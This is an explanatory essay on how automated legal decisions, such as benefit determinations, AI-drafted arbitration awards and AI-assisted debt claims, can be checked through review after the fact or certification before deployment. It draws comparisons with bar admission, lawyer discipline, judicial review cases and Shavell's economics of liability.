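# Oversight of Automated Legal Decisions: Review After the Fact Compared with Certification Before Deployment

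## Automated legal decisions and the points at which they can be checked

Software now applies the law to individual cases. Government agencies use it to work out who qualifies for a benefit, an American arbitration body uses it to draft awards, and an English law firm uses it to chase small debts through the courts. People can check what such software does at two broad stages. Review after the fact (*ex post*) means checking a decision once it exists, through an appeal, a court case, a complaint, an audit, professional discipline or a claim for damages. Certification before deployment (*ex ante*) means showing that a system meets set standards before anyone may use it. Governments and regulators have to decide how much to rely on each.

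An automated legal decision is one in which software applies the law to a particular person's facts, even if a human formally adopts the result. In a benefit determination, for example, someone applies for help with the rent, software compares the applicant's income with the limits in the regulations, and the agency pays or refuses.

Another example comes from arbitration, a private procedure in which the parties to a dispute agree to accept the ruling, called an award, of a person outside the dispute. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* handles two-party commercial and construction disputes that are argued on documents alone, if both parties agree to use it. The software summarises the case, analyses the main issues and drafts a proposed award, which a human arbitrator then revises and issues. The service had yet to produce its first award in March 2026, according to Quinn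 Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's note on the service.

The last example is a court claim that software prepares for a client. Garfield.Law, a firm in England, offers businesses an AI assistant that helps them recover unpaid debts through the small claims process, up to trial. The client approves each step before the software takes it.

Unlike a benefit refusal or an arbitration award, a claim form binds nobody, since the debtor can defend the claim and the court can reject it. It still fits the definition, because the software applies law to the client's facts to work out what the debtor owes and what to do next, and the client adopts the result. Legal work for clients is also worth studying alongside binding decisions because regulators of legal services have had to choose between approving software in advance and disciplining someone later, much as they do with human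 lawyers, who go through bar admission and then face discipline.

The regulation of Garfield.Law combines approval before trading with a remedy afterwards. The firm needed authorisation (permission to provide regulated legal services) from the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, before it could trade as a regulated firm. The SRA first looked at how the firm would check the quality of its work, keep client information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. Named solicitors also answer for everything the system produces. The authorisation belongs to the firm, and the SRA examined the software as part of the firm's way of working.

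### Written rules, learned patterns and human signatures

A rules-based system applies legal rules that people have written into its code. If the regulations set an income limit, a programmer writes a line of code that compares the claimant's income with that limit. The same facts always give the same result, and anyone with access to the code can trace how the facts led to the result.

The main work in automating a legal rule is translating it into code. *Responsible automatically processable regulation* (Guitton, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of overtaking on a road. Traffic law commonly requires a "suitable gap" in front of the vehicle ahead. Software cannot apply "suitable", so somebody has to turn it into a distance that varies with speed, acceleration and weather. A court could settle the meaning case by case, but the programmer has to settle it for every case in advance.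 If nobody is watching for vague words, the programmer may do so without noticing that it is a legal question.

This makes it harder than it looks to say which systems are simple. Canada's federal government has a rulebook for automated decisions, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rulebook leaves out software that only performs calculations or carries out straightforward criteria in the law, such as a minimum age of 18. It takes in software whose rules rest on human judgment. An age limit probably does pass into code untouched. A "suitable gap" does not, and a good deal of benefits law looks more like the gap. (An age check that turns a claimant away is an automated legal decision all the same, whichever side of the Canadian line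 it falls.)

A large language model, the kind of generative AI most used for legal text, learns statistical patterns from a very large body of writing and then composes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or piece of a word. No line of code contains the income limit, and no chain of written rules connects the facts to the answer. The same question can get different answers on different days. Robert Buckland, a British politician who has also sat as a part-time judge, writes in *AI, Judges and Judgement* that such models produce new samples that resemble the data they learned from. This helps explain their best-known fault in legal work, which is making up case citations that look very much like real ones.

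Real systems often combine the two, and some use neither. For example, a statistical model that scores claims for likely fraud has learned its patterns from data, as a language model has, but it outputs a number instead of prose.

How much the human does is separate from how the software works. The system may decide alone, or it may produce a draft that a person signs. Buckland distinguishes tools that help a human judge from courts where an AI judge decides alone, and classes most, if not all, existing judicial uses as tools. The Canadian guide covers the whole range, including cases where the software only writes a summary that an officer reads before deciding, on the grounds that the summary contributes to the decision.

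In *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a care provider and its representative association lost an arbitration over roughly 1.2 million Canadian dollars in back payments because the arbitrator held that they had missed a 90-day deadline. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a commentary on the later court judgment, reports that an AI system had made up the cases and scholarly works at the centre of the arbitrator's reasoning. Although the arbitrator had issued the award as his own, the Québec Superior Court held that he had in effect delegated his authority. It set the award aside and gave the parties 60 days to choose another arbitrator. The court did not object to AI assistance as such, and the award could have stood if the arbitrator had checked the authorities or if the false ones had been marginal.

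### One benefits system from design to dispute

Suppose a national agency pays a winter heating supplement to pensioners who live alone on a low income, and commissions software to handle the claims. (The agency and its figures are imaginary.) Written rules determine who qualifies. A language model reads claimants' letters and writes a short summary of each. If the result under the rules is yes, the agency pays with no human involved. If it is no, an officer looks at the result and the summary and signs the refusal.

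The first opportunity to check comes at the design stage, when the team turns the statute's wording into tests the software can apply. For example, the team might decide that a person "lives alone" if the population register lists no other adult at that address. A lawyer in the agency can compare this test with the statute and judge whether it is a fair reading, and so can an outsider if the agency publishes its rules. Neither can tell from the documents how often the register is out of date. For this stage, Guitton and colleagues propose that several people with different backgrounds independently mark the vague passages and write down their own readings before trying to agree on a common one. If they cannot agree and the project goes ahead, the software should include all the readings and show users that another interpretation is possible.

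Next the agency tests the system on 2,000 old claims that officers have already decided. The software reaches the same decision as the officer in 1,940 of them. A tester can review the other 60 to find out whether the software or the officer was right, and can compare error rates between, say, widowed and divorced claimants. Some of the 1,940 matching decisions may also be wrong, since the software and the officer may have made the same mistake. The tester also learns nothing about kinds of claimant who do not appear in the old files.

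Between testing and launch, someone from outside the project can review the whole file, which contains the rules, the test results and a description of the data. In Canada this is a peer review, and the department publishes the review or a summary before the system goes live. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* is written for the departments that commission these reviews and the experts who carry them out. Certification would also happen at this stage, including the conformity assessment that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A certifier sees much the same documents as a peer reviewer but can refuse approval as well as advise.

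The agency then launches in one region. For the first time, the people checking the system can see live claims, including those with missing documents or unusual households, and can telephone a claimant to find out whether the answer was right. They see only a few cases, though, and the decisions already affect real people. The Canadian guide counts a pilot as in production if its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, whereas a system running on sample data falls outside the directive. Garfield.Law similarly had closer oversight of claims during its initial launch phase.

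Six months later the agency replaces its link to the population register with a faster one. The new link keeps a person at an old address until that person reports the move, although no rule in the software has changed. Under the Canadian guide, an existing assessment remains in place after security patches and routine maintenance, but an upgrade to the system's analytical capabilities, a different group of clients or a new service calls for a new one. A new data link appears on neither list, so the need for a new assessment would depend on the guide's general test, which is whether the change could affect the decision. Someone checking the update can see what the engineers altered, if they kept a record, and can run the 2,000 old claims again. The rerun would not reveal the address problem, because the old files contain the old register entries.

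Updates to real systems can be extensive. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of 9 July 2026, for version 1.6 of the AI Arbitrator platform, list 27 repaired faults. Many are cosmetic, but two concern how awards are decided. The software could determine an award from an incomplete analysis of the issues, and arbitrators could move on to the sums awarded before giving their required feedback on those issues. Four known faults remained, including a page that may wrongly indicate that the claimant filed no position statement. It is unclear from the notes whether any of these faults affected an actual award, but a person who had approved an earlier version would have approved software containing the faults that were later repaired.

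At the imaginary agency, a 78-year-old widow applies. Her son moved out in the spring, but the new link still places him at her address. She mentions the move in the last paragraph of her letter, and the language model's summary leaves it out. The next person who could catch the error is the officer, who has the "no" from the rules, a summary consistent with it, and the letter itself, but signs without opening the letter.

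The widow receives a refusal stating that she does not live alone. She knows who sleeps in her house, which nobody at the agency knows, but she cannot see the register test, the change of link, or whether her neighbours have had the same letter. If she asks the agency to reconsider, a second officer can read her whole letter and ask for proof of the son's new tenancy. If that fails, a tribunal can hear her and decide for itself whether she lives alone. She might also seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it reached the best decision. The court would ask whether the agency may treat a register entry as proof of how someone lives, and it would need to see the rule to answer that.

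The court can see that rule, or the summary that the officer read, only if the agency recorded it months earlier. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) sets out a framework for keeping records at every stage, from commissioning and design through deployment and use to later investigation. The framework draws on English administrative law, which developed to hold human officials to account. In the widow's claim, where the tribunal would otherwise have only her evidence and a refusal letter, the agency would need to record at least the version of the software in use that day, the register entry it read, the summary, and anything the officer changed.

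The last check comes a year after launch, when an auditor takes 10,000 refusals and compares the register with tax records. In 700 of them, the other adult had been paying tax from a different address. The auditor can find a pattern that no single file would show, but learns almost nothing about any one household. Canada's directive calls for departments to do something similar, by setting up processes to monitor a system's outcomes on a schedule.

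### Checking a decision and checking a system

Review after the fact usually examines one decision, while certification examines the system that makes all of them. The tribunal hears from the widow, decides whether to believe her, and can order the agency to pay her, but it has no particular reason to ask about the other claimants. The certifier has the rules and the error rates for 2,000 claims but never meets a claimant.

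The decision to refuse the widow contains two faults that look alike from her file alone. The outdated register entry is a systemic error, meaning a fault in the system itself that recurs in every case of the same kind. The omission from the summary, however, may be a one-off error that the model would not repeat if it processed the letter again.

The same contrast appears in real cases involving invented legal authorities. In Québec, a court found them in one award after the losing side complained, and annulled it. In England, the SRA asked about the risk before Garfield.Law had a client, and the firm's system cannot propose case law. This restriction applies to every claim the firm prepares, and the SRA accepted it without having a wrong claim to examine.

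The timing of a check does not always determine whether it examines the system or a single decision. An audit of past decisions examines the system, but only after the 700 pensioners have gone a winter without the money. An officer who signs a refusal, or a Garfield client who approves a letter to a debtor, examines a single decision before it takes effect. Judicial review can examine both the decision and the system. A court that holds the register test unlawful in the widow's case has also ruled on a test that the software applies to everybody.

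## How lawyers are checked before and after they start to practise

Regulators have long checked lawyers both before and after they start to practise. They decide whom to admit, and they deal with complaints about the lawyers they admitted, sometimes decades later.

In most American states, a would-be lawyer completes four years of college and three years at a law school accredited by the American Bar Association, then takes the state's bar examination. The exam usually has multiple-choice questions, essays and a practical exercise. In *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?*, Markovic (2022) objects that the exam rewards speed and memory and leaves out negotiation and talking to clients. Most states also require a separate exam in professional ethics, and the state checks each applicant's character, including any criminal record or past dishonesty. In England and Wales, a future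 solicitor normally needs a degree or its equivalent, passes the two stages of the Solicitors Qualifying Examination, completes two years of work experience and meets the Solicitors Regulation Authority's character requirements.

The American bar exam keeps out fewer people than is often assumed, because most states let candidates retake it as often as they like. Nearly 90% of 2017 graduates of accredited law schools passed a bar exam within two years. Wisconsin admits most of its lawyers without the exam. Its diploma privilege lets graduates of the state's two law schools qualify based on their degrees, although the Wisconsin Board of Bar Examiners still investigates their character.

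### Which work needs a licence

These checks protect a client only if the adviser had to go through them. American states apply that requirement very broadly by banning the unauthorised practice of law, or doing legal work for others without a lawyer's licence. The definition varies from state to state, but it commonly covers appearing in court, advising people on how the law applies to their own circumstances, and preparing legal documents for them. Unauthorised practice is a crime in California, where the State Bar, which licenses and disciplines lawyers, also closes down illegal practices. It recently seized one in Tustin after an immigrant had paid the owner, who was not a lawyer, thousands of dollars for immigration work that was never delivered.

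England and Wales start from the other end. The Legal Services Act 2007 lists six reserved legal activities, which only authorised (or specifically exempt) people may carry out:

- appearing in court on someone's behalf
- conducting litigation
- preparing certain documents about property or court proceedings
- preparing the papers for probate, the court's confirmation of who may deal with a dead person's estate
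- the work of a notary
- administering oaths

Anyone may sell legal advice that falls outside the list, although a few fields, such as immigration, have rules of their own.

Suppose a retired bank clerk charges a neighbour £100 to explain how she can leave her house to her nephew, and then writes her will. In California the clerk has probably committed an offence. In England the clerk needs no licence, because neither the advice nor the will is reserved work. If the neighbour dies and the clerk charges the nephew for preparing the probate papers, the clerk does need a licence, because that work is reserved. *‘Fit and proper’ coders?* (Bell and Rogers, 2022), written from Australia, describes English rules as more permissive than Australia's and the rules in most of the United States as less permissive.

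### Whether the bar examination picks out better lawyers

The examination is supposed to keep out people who would serve clients badly. This is hard to test because nobody can observe how people who never passed would have practised.

*Putting the Bar to the Test* compared the exam scores of 524 recently admitted Nevada lawyers with the quality of their work. Supervisors, colleagues and judges rated the lawyers from 1 to 5 on 26 skills, including legal reasoning and writing. Exam scores were only weakly related to these ratings. A lawyer whose exam score was one standard deviation higher got ratings about 0.2 points higher from judges, about 0.1 points higher from supervisors, and no higher from colleagues.

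The study treats these differences as too small to matter in practice. That may slightly underrate the exam, because the raters bunched their scores towards the top (no colleague gave less than 2.5), and a fifth of a point means more when scores are so close together. The lawyers also nominated their own raters. The biggest limitation is that everyone in the sample had eventually passed, so the study can show whether a high pass predicts better work than a narrow one, but not much about the people the exam kept out.

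Most other studies use professional discipline as the measure. Markovic reviews three that found a link between exam results and discipline. In Tennessee, lawyers who passed on the second attempt were twice as likely to face discipline as those who passed on the first. A Connecticut study found a similar pattern, but the exam result had no separate effect once the researchers accounted for the lawyers' grades and law schools. Graduates of less prestigious schools more often work alone or in small firms, where a missed call can lead to a complaint. The third study, in California, had no individual exam scores, so the researchers estimated them from the law schools the lawyers had attended.

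Four states that abolished the diploma privilege in the 1980s provide better evidence, because some of their lawyers had entered without the exam and later ones had to pass it. Rozema (2021), in *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, found that the two groups received public sanctions at similar rates for the first ten years of their careers. A small difference then appeared and grew to a modest one after twenty years. By Markovic's account of the figures, 5.1% of lawyers would have received a sanction within 25 years without the exam requirement, compared with 3.9% with it.

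If the exam worked by excluding people who did not know enough law, we would expect the difference to show early, so it is odd that an exam taken at 26 should start to matter at 40. All four states also adopted the separate ethics exam at about the same time, and one tightened its character checks, so Rozema's estimate measures the combined effect of all these changes.

Markovic studied Wisconsin, where lawyers who sat the exam practise alongside lawyers who did not. He collected 666 public disciplinary decisions from 2005 to 2019. Lawyers admitted without the exam, under the diploma privilege, made up 62.9% of the state's active lawyers and accounted for 62.0% of the decisions, or 64.0% when lawyers based outside the state were excluded. Neither figure differs significantly from their share of the profession. If skipping the exam had raised the rate of discipline as much as Rozema estimated,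 these lawyers should have accounted for about 69%. Wisconsin does not require either group to take the ethics exam, which suggests that the ethics exam may have produced some of the effect in the other four states.

Such a comparison is more likely to come out even in Wisconsin than elsewhere, because the state's pass mark is low, most of its firms are tiny, and local lawyers think well of both law schools. Everyone in the sample had also studied law for three years. The result is therefore evidence that the exam adds little to a law degree and a character check, but it does not show what would happen if a state dropped all three.

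Discipline is also a flawed measure because most of it concerns things other than competence. Only 12.9% of the Wisconsin decisions involved a lack of competence, and in Connecticut the figure was 4%. Lawyers get into trouble for neglecting clients, mishandling their money and hiding conflicts of interest, and an exam on contract law is unlikely to predict much of that.

Setting the pass mark also requires judgement, as California's February 2025 exam showed. After candidates reported serious problems on the day, the testing expert recommended a raw pass mark of 560. The examiners proposed 534, two standard errors lower, to allow for these problems, according to an email from the State Bar of California (2025). The state's supreme court agreed, and a record 55.9% passed. ChatGPT had written 29 of the 200 multiple-choice questions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Over 200 More California Bar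 Takers to Pass After New Adjustment*. Lowering the mark may well have been fair to the candidates, but it gave some of them a licence without changing how much law they knew.

### Complaints, sanctions and compensation

Once a lawyer is in practice, the regulator mostly waits for someone to complain. In the year to June 2025, California opened a record 21,205 cases, some of them about people who are not lawyers. It disciplined 154 lawyers, disbarring 69 of them, according to the State Bar of California's *Annual Discipline Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). Another 745 cases of minor misconduct ended in a warning letter or an agreement without discipline. The state has 278,430 licensed lawyers, according to the State Bar's *State Bar Releases 2025 Digital Annual Report*, so about one in 1,800 was disciplined that year.

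The figures for England and Wales follow a similar pattern. The SRA reviewed 8,955 reports of possible misconduct in the six months to April 2026 and referred 1,322 of them, about one in seven, for investigation. These figures come from Global Legal Post's *SRA investigations rise as misconduct reports jump by more than half*, which also gives a 58% increase in reports over two years. The SRA can impose some penalties itself and takes the most serious cases to an independent tribunal, which can fine solicitors without limit, suspend them or strike them off. The tribunal received 164 cases in 2025, in a profession of 179,425, and striking off was its most common sanction, according to the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In 2022/23 the tribunal struck off 63 solicitors, suspended 13 and fined 23, according to Legal Futures' *SRA issues £1.5m in fines since enhanced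 power came on stream*.

It is hard to tell from these numbers whether discipline works well. Many complaints have no merit, so a low rate of sanctions does not necessarily mean that regulators are lax. But Markovic points out that clients often cannot tell when their lawyer has done something wrong, and those cases never enter the count. The 58% rise in reports may also reflect a greater willingness to complain rather than worse behaviour by solicitors.

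California closes cases against lawyers that lead to no discipline in 131 days on average, but those that reach the State Bar's own court take 757 days, up from 517 five years earlier. One lawyer, Drexel Bradshaw, managed the assets of an elderly client and had her trust pay a building company he secretly controlled about $150,000 for repairs. The State Bar filed charges in 2016. An appeal panel cleared him in 2018, but the state's supreme court sent the case back and did not order his disbarment until July 2025.

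Discipline punishes the lawyer and protects later clients, but it does not usually compensate the client who was harmed. That client can sue for malpractice, which generally requires proof that the lawyer fell below the standard of the profession and that this caused the loss. A successful claim may recover little if the lawyer has no money, so the SRA requires the firms it regulates to carry insurance. This requirement is a check both before and after a firm starts to practise, because the firm cannot practise without insurance and the insurer pays when something has gone wrong. Most American states let lawyers practise uninsured, with Oregon and Idaho among the exceptions.

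Compensation funds deal mainly with dishonesty. The English fund can pay members of the public and small businesses whose money a solicitor has stolen or failed to account for, according to the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *About the SRA*. The State Bar of California reports that California's equivalent paid nearly $3.7 million to at least 325 people in fiscal 2023, or around $11,000 each. A client who received honest but wrong advice has to rely on a malpractice claim.

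### How far the comparison carries over to software

A licence to practise law covers many situations that the candidate was never examined on. The state accepts this because it expects a lawyer to notice when a case is unusual, and then to look something up, ask the client another question or turn the work down. There is less reason to expect this of software. A rules-based system may ignore a fact that none of its rules covers, and a language model's answer can be just as fluent when it has misinterpreted the question.

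A regulator can also question a lawyer about a decision. The lawyer may lie, but lying to a regulator is a ground for discipline. Several of the English tribunal's notable cases in 2025 concerned misleading statements to clients, courts or the SRA. If someone asks a language model why it gave certain advice last month, the model will compose new text, which may have little to do with how it produced the advice. The threat of losing their livelihood presumably keeps many lawyers careful, even if they never appear before a tribunal. That threat has no obvious equivalent for a program, though it does for the people who sell it.

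The largest practical difference between solicitors and software is scale. A solicitor who misunderstands when the time limit for suing over a debt begins to run might give the wrong date to perhaps 40 clients a year, while the solicitor across the street gets it right. A program with the same error and 10,000 users would give the wrong date to all of them. Once someone finds the mistake, however, it is easier to correct in software, because one change to the code can correct the answer for every later user, whereas teaching one solicitor the rule doesn't correct the others who have it wrong.

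Because software is so easy to correct, a program may change the day after a regulator approves it. A lawyer's licence also goes out of date, but more slowly. The average lawyer in Markovic's disciplinary cases had been in practice for more than 23 years, and states rely on compulsory continuing education to keep lawyers current, without making them retake the exam. Software is at least easy to re-examine, because an engineer can run the old test cases after each update.

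The poor record of bar exams is only weak evidence against certifying software, because bar exams test legal work indirectly. Candidates recall rules under time pressure, and examiners infer from their answers how they will handle client work years later. A tester can give a program the work itself before any client is involved, as the imaginary benefits agency did with its 2,000 old claims. Studies of lawyers cannot show how well such tests predict a program's later performance.

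Claudia Haupt, a law professor at Northeastern University, argues in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* that regulators should begin with the rules they already have. Professionals are subject to licensing, malpractice liability and duties of loyalty and care because their clients lack the knowledge to judge the advice they receive. Clients still lack that knowledge when part of the advice comes from a machine. Haupt would therefore regulate the relationship between the professional and the client, and apply the rules to software through the people who choose to use it. On this view, a lawyer who passes on a program's answer has adopted it, and must know enough about the program to supervise it.

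The case of the Québec arbitrator who relied on invented authorities fits this argument. The parties had appointed him, his name was on the award, and the court set it aside without needing a special law about AI. Similarly, the SRA can hold Garfield.Law's named solicitors responsible for the firm's system.

Haupt sees two places where the existing rules fall short. Discipline changes a lawyer's behaviour through the threat of sanctions, and a machine-learning system will not mend its ways for fear of a tribunal. A regulator might go after the programmers instead, but this becomes harder to justify the further the system's behaviour departs from anything they wrote. The other gap opens when no professional stands between the software and the client. There, she argues, the system itself should need a licence in advance. (How malpractice law would treat its supplier is a separate matter.)

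Haupt wrote before ChatGPT, when she could say that AI rarely gave advice on its own and that licensing the supervising professional was enough for the time being. People now put legal questions directly to chatbots, so the case she treated as an exception has become common. Her position would seem to require much more advance approval today than it did then. Her argument also depends on the professional actually supervising the AI, which the Québec arbitrator did not do.

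Bell and Rogers consider the coders, entrepreneurs and non-practising lawyers who design legal software and sell it directly to the public, with no practising lawyer involved. They argue that because people design software for a purpose, a regulator can ask whether those people are "fit and proper", as it does with would-be lawyers. They worry that customers may not realise that the provider is not a lawyer, and may have little or no redress if the advice is bad.

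Bell and Rogers also make an argument about fairness. Lawyers accept the burdens of regulation partly in return for a protected market, which sociologists call the "regulative bargain". If an unregulated company can sell much the same service, lawyers keep the burdens but lose some of the protection, and Bell and Rogers doubt that this can last. Their argument supports treating lawyers and these companies alike, but easing the rules for lawyers would also achieve that. Bell and Rogers compare leaving the rules as they are with a "passive" and an "active" way of regulating the companies, which differ in how much work the regulator has to do. They do not recommend any of the three, and they warn that heavy rules could deprive the public of some of the cheaper legal help that the software might provide.

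A company whose software asks customers about their families and then writes their wills risks prosecution in an American state with a broad ban on unlicensed legal practice, however good the wills are. In England, the same company needs no licence if no solicitor is involved, so there is none to withdraw. Its customers are not protected by the SRA's insurance rules or compensation fund. They could still sue for breach of contract or negligence, but a fault in a will tends to be discovered only after the customer has died.

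## The case for review after the fact

English will-writing companies work almost entirely under review after the fact. Nobody approves their software, and a court looks at one of their wills only if somebody brings a claim. There is a serious case for treating automated legal decisions in much the same way, although the lack of prior approval may look like a mistake by Parliament.

The case rests largely on how little anyone can know about a system before people use it. The tester at the imaginary benefits agency had 2,000 old files, but they could not show what would happen to a claimant whose son moved out after the agency changed its data link. The tribunal can hear from that claimant. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), an article on liability for AI, argues that even sophisticated risk assessments and compliance checks cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in real use.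 A judge who decides afterwards can examine what has already happened, using evidence that each party had a reason to find.

Real cases also help clarify vague legal terms. Before launch, the agency has to decide what "lives alone" means for lodgers, students home for the holidays and a carer who stays four nights a week, and it will not think of everyone. A tribunal can wait until a carer's case comes up, hear how the household works, and give reasons that later tribunals can follow or refine.

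Certification also delays the benefits of software that works. Suppose the software is sound and cuts the time for a decision from ten weeks to a day. If certification takes a year, pensioners who apply during that year still wait ten weeks for heating money, and the delay makes nobody safer. They are unlikely to complain, since they do not know that decisions could be faster.

Certification also pays nobody. A certifier who spots the address fault can insist on a correction, but the widow needs someone with the power to give her the supplement, and she may want a hearing for its own sake. Sales (2025), in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, recalls the UK Supreme Court's explanation of why procedure has to be fair: people regard themselves as responsible agents, who should have a chance to take part in decisions about them. (The text is a lecture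 that Lord Sales, a judge of that court, gave in Singapore in August 2025.)

### Appeal, judicial review and the right to contest

An appeal on the merits is the fullest check on a single decision. The tribunal hears evidence that the agency may never have had and decides the case afresh. The widow brings her son's tenancy agreement, the tribunal finds that she lives alone, and the agency pays. Because the tribunal makes its own decision, she can win without knowing that the data link exists, and the tribunal can correct the error without finding out what caused it.

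Judicial review considers only whether a decision was lawful, and Sales sets out the main grounds. The court asks whether the public body stayed within its legal powers, whether it followed a fair process, and whether its decision fell within the range of reasonable responses. In some cases it also asks whether the decision was proportionate. Statutes on human rights, discrimination and data protection add further grounds. Besides challenging the register test itself, the widow might argue that the agency never gave her a chance to respond to the entry.

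Such a challenge succeeded in *Johnson*, an English case of 2020. Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, falls when a claimant's earnings rise. To make the calculation easy to automate, the regulations counted whatever pay arrived in each monthly period, whichever month's work it was for. This could harm a claimant whose period followed the calendar month and who was paid on the 1st. If 1 June was a Sunday, her employer would pay her on Friday 30 May, so two salaries would arrive in May and her benefit for that month would drop sharply. The government argued that a system serving millions needs a simple input. The Court of Appeal held that no reasonable decision-maker could justify the hardship the rule caused.

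A certifier who compared the software with the regulations would have found no discrepancy, because the fault was in the regulations. Anyone could have predicted the harm in *Johnson* by checking a calendar, though, so the case is not really an example of unforeseeable harm. The court had the power to overrule a government that considered the problem tolerable, which an adviser inside the department would not have had.

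The second case in the lecture, *Bridges*, concerned police use of live facial recognition in South Wales. The ruling matters to any public body that buys software, although matching faces to a watchlist is not an automated legal decision. Mr Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged two uses of the system while the police were trialling it. The lower court saw no evidence that the software discriminated, so it concluded that the police had nothing more to do. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the police had a continuing duty to enquire and had not satisfied themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable racial bias. It also found that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

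Mr Bridges had to prove only that the police had not properly checked the software for bias, not that it was biased. Review after the fact thus produced a duty to test, which other forces must take into account before they deploy anything similar. Sales draws the general lesson that judicial review both corrects an unlawful act and develops principles that government lawyers apply when they advise on later policies or systems. This is plausible, and *Bridges* fits it well, but Sales presents it partly as a hope, and the lecture does not trace any ruling to a change in a later system.

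Lord Sales argues that no single mechanism, including the courts, is enough. He expects judicial review to fill gaps where countries such as the UK rely on unenforceable guidance. Data protection law is binding, but it has produced far fewer reported cases than administrative law. Complaints go first to a regulator, and much of the litigation ends in a tribunal that cannot set binding precedents, so data protection law gives officials less concrete guidance.

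Data protection law covers private companies as well as public bodies, so it provides a right that judicial review cannot. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

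The UK inherited this rule and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in effect moving from a restriction in advance towards permission with a challenge afterwards. By Sales's account, the prohibition now covers only especially sensitive data, such as medical records. For other data, an organisation may automate the decision on any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, provided it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

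Both versions cover only decisions that are "solely" automated. The benefits agency might argue that the rule does not apply because an officer signed the widow's refusal. That is harder to argue under the 2025 Act, because the test is whether a human was meaningfully involved, and this officer never opened her letter. The right is also limited to individuals, so a building company that lost a claim because of software could not use it.

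*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions. At the time, proposals for regulating AI in the United States had concentrated on system-wide measures such as impact assessments and audits. Kaminski and Urban present the right as an addition to regulation in advance and model it on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. They sort such rights into four types, based on whether lawmakers write out the details beforehand or leave a general standard for someone to interpret later, and whether people get only a procedure or also a substantive ground on which to win.

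The GDPR gives people a right to contest a decision but specifies very little about how, and regulators had not filled the gap when Kaminski and Urban wrote. One of their comparisons is the Fair Credit Billing Act, which governs disputed credit card charges in the United States. A cardholder has 60 days to object in writing, and the card company must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles. For someone without a lawyer, a timetable like that is probably more useful than a broadly worded right.

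American government agencies already owe people due process, which *Challenging the Machine* points out requires notice that the recipient can understand and a chance to object. In *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), which the computer scientist Bellovin discusses in a talk in *Contestability*, a federal appeals court ruled against a state that had refused benefits because of a mistaken database match, partly because the state had not provided due process. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) add that individual challenges can reveal systemic errors, which would also help other people affected by them.

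### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

Some losses remain after a decision has been corrected. A widow who was wrongly denied money and receives it in April has still spent the winter without it, and a client whose claim expired because a program gave the wrong time limit has nothing left to appeal. Damages are meant to compensate for such losses. In economic theory, they also deter carelessness by making it expensive.

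Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, has given the standard account of how liability leads suppliers to take care. Let x be what a supplier spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm an accident causes. Society does best when the total, x + p(x)h, is as low as possible. Under strict liability the supplier pays for every accident, so this total is also its own expected cost, and it chooses the best level of care without an official setting it. Under a negligence rule the supplier pays only if it took less care than the court requires. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that the result is the same if the court sets that requirement correctly, but to do so the court needs to know how much care was worth taking.

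Both results depend on assumptions that often fail. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation is the better control: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the wrongdoer could pay for the harm, whether the wrongdoer would be sued, and what each system costs to administer.

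Liability draws on what the parties to an automated legal decision already know. The supplier knows its own software, and a widow knows who lives in her house, while a regulator starts out knowing neither. But the person harmed also has to recognise the harm. If a program wrongly tells a client that the deadline for suing has passed, the client will probably drop the case and never learn that two years were left. Shavell argues that liability works well when victims naturally observe how harm comes about, and that regulation may do better when finding out takes official effort. Liability therefore tends to suit mistakes about a claimant's own life, which the claimant can notice, while regulation may be better suited to mistakes about the law.

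The cases also differ in whether the party responsible can pay. A government usually can, as Australia's did when it refunded A$740 million after its Robodebt scheme wrongly averaged people's incomes. A small company may not be able to. Suppose the wrong time limit costs 10,000 users £1,000 each, a total of £10 million, and a £100,000 legal review would cut the chance of the error from 5% to 1%. The review is worth doing because it reduces the expected loss by £400,000. But a company with only £500,000 can lose no more than that, so the review saves it an expected £20,000. That is less than the review costs, so the company will skip it and close down if the error occurs.

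A wrongdoer also has less reason to take care if nobody sues. Legal software often deals in small sums, and Shavell notes that victims will not bring a suit that costs more than they lost, even when a trivial precaution would have prevented the loss. In theory, a court can correct for this by raising damages. If only one victim in 20 sues, an award of 20 times the loss restores the incentive to take care. However, courts rarely have a reliable estimate of how many victims did not sue, and a larger award does little to deter a company that could not have paid the ordinary one.

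The most distinctive argument for review after the fact is that it costs less to run. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, imagines a restaurant where a $2,000 sprinkler system would reduce the risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. The sprinklers reduce the expected loss by $3,000, more than they cost, so the restaurant should have them. A regulator who inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each to check for sprinklers. A court checks only after a fire, so if the restaurant has installed sprinklers to avoid paying damages, the expected cost of checking is 1% of $500, or $5. Random inspections reduce the regulator's expected cost, but it remains higher than the court's.

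A court can therefore afford to investigate each case much more thoroughly. In the example, a regulator's inspection is worthwhile only up to a cost of $1,000 per restaurant, while a court's inquiry is worthwhile up to $100,000. This gives an economic reason to believe that courts judge better on real facts, because there are few enough cases to spend money on each.

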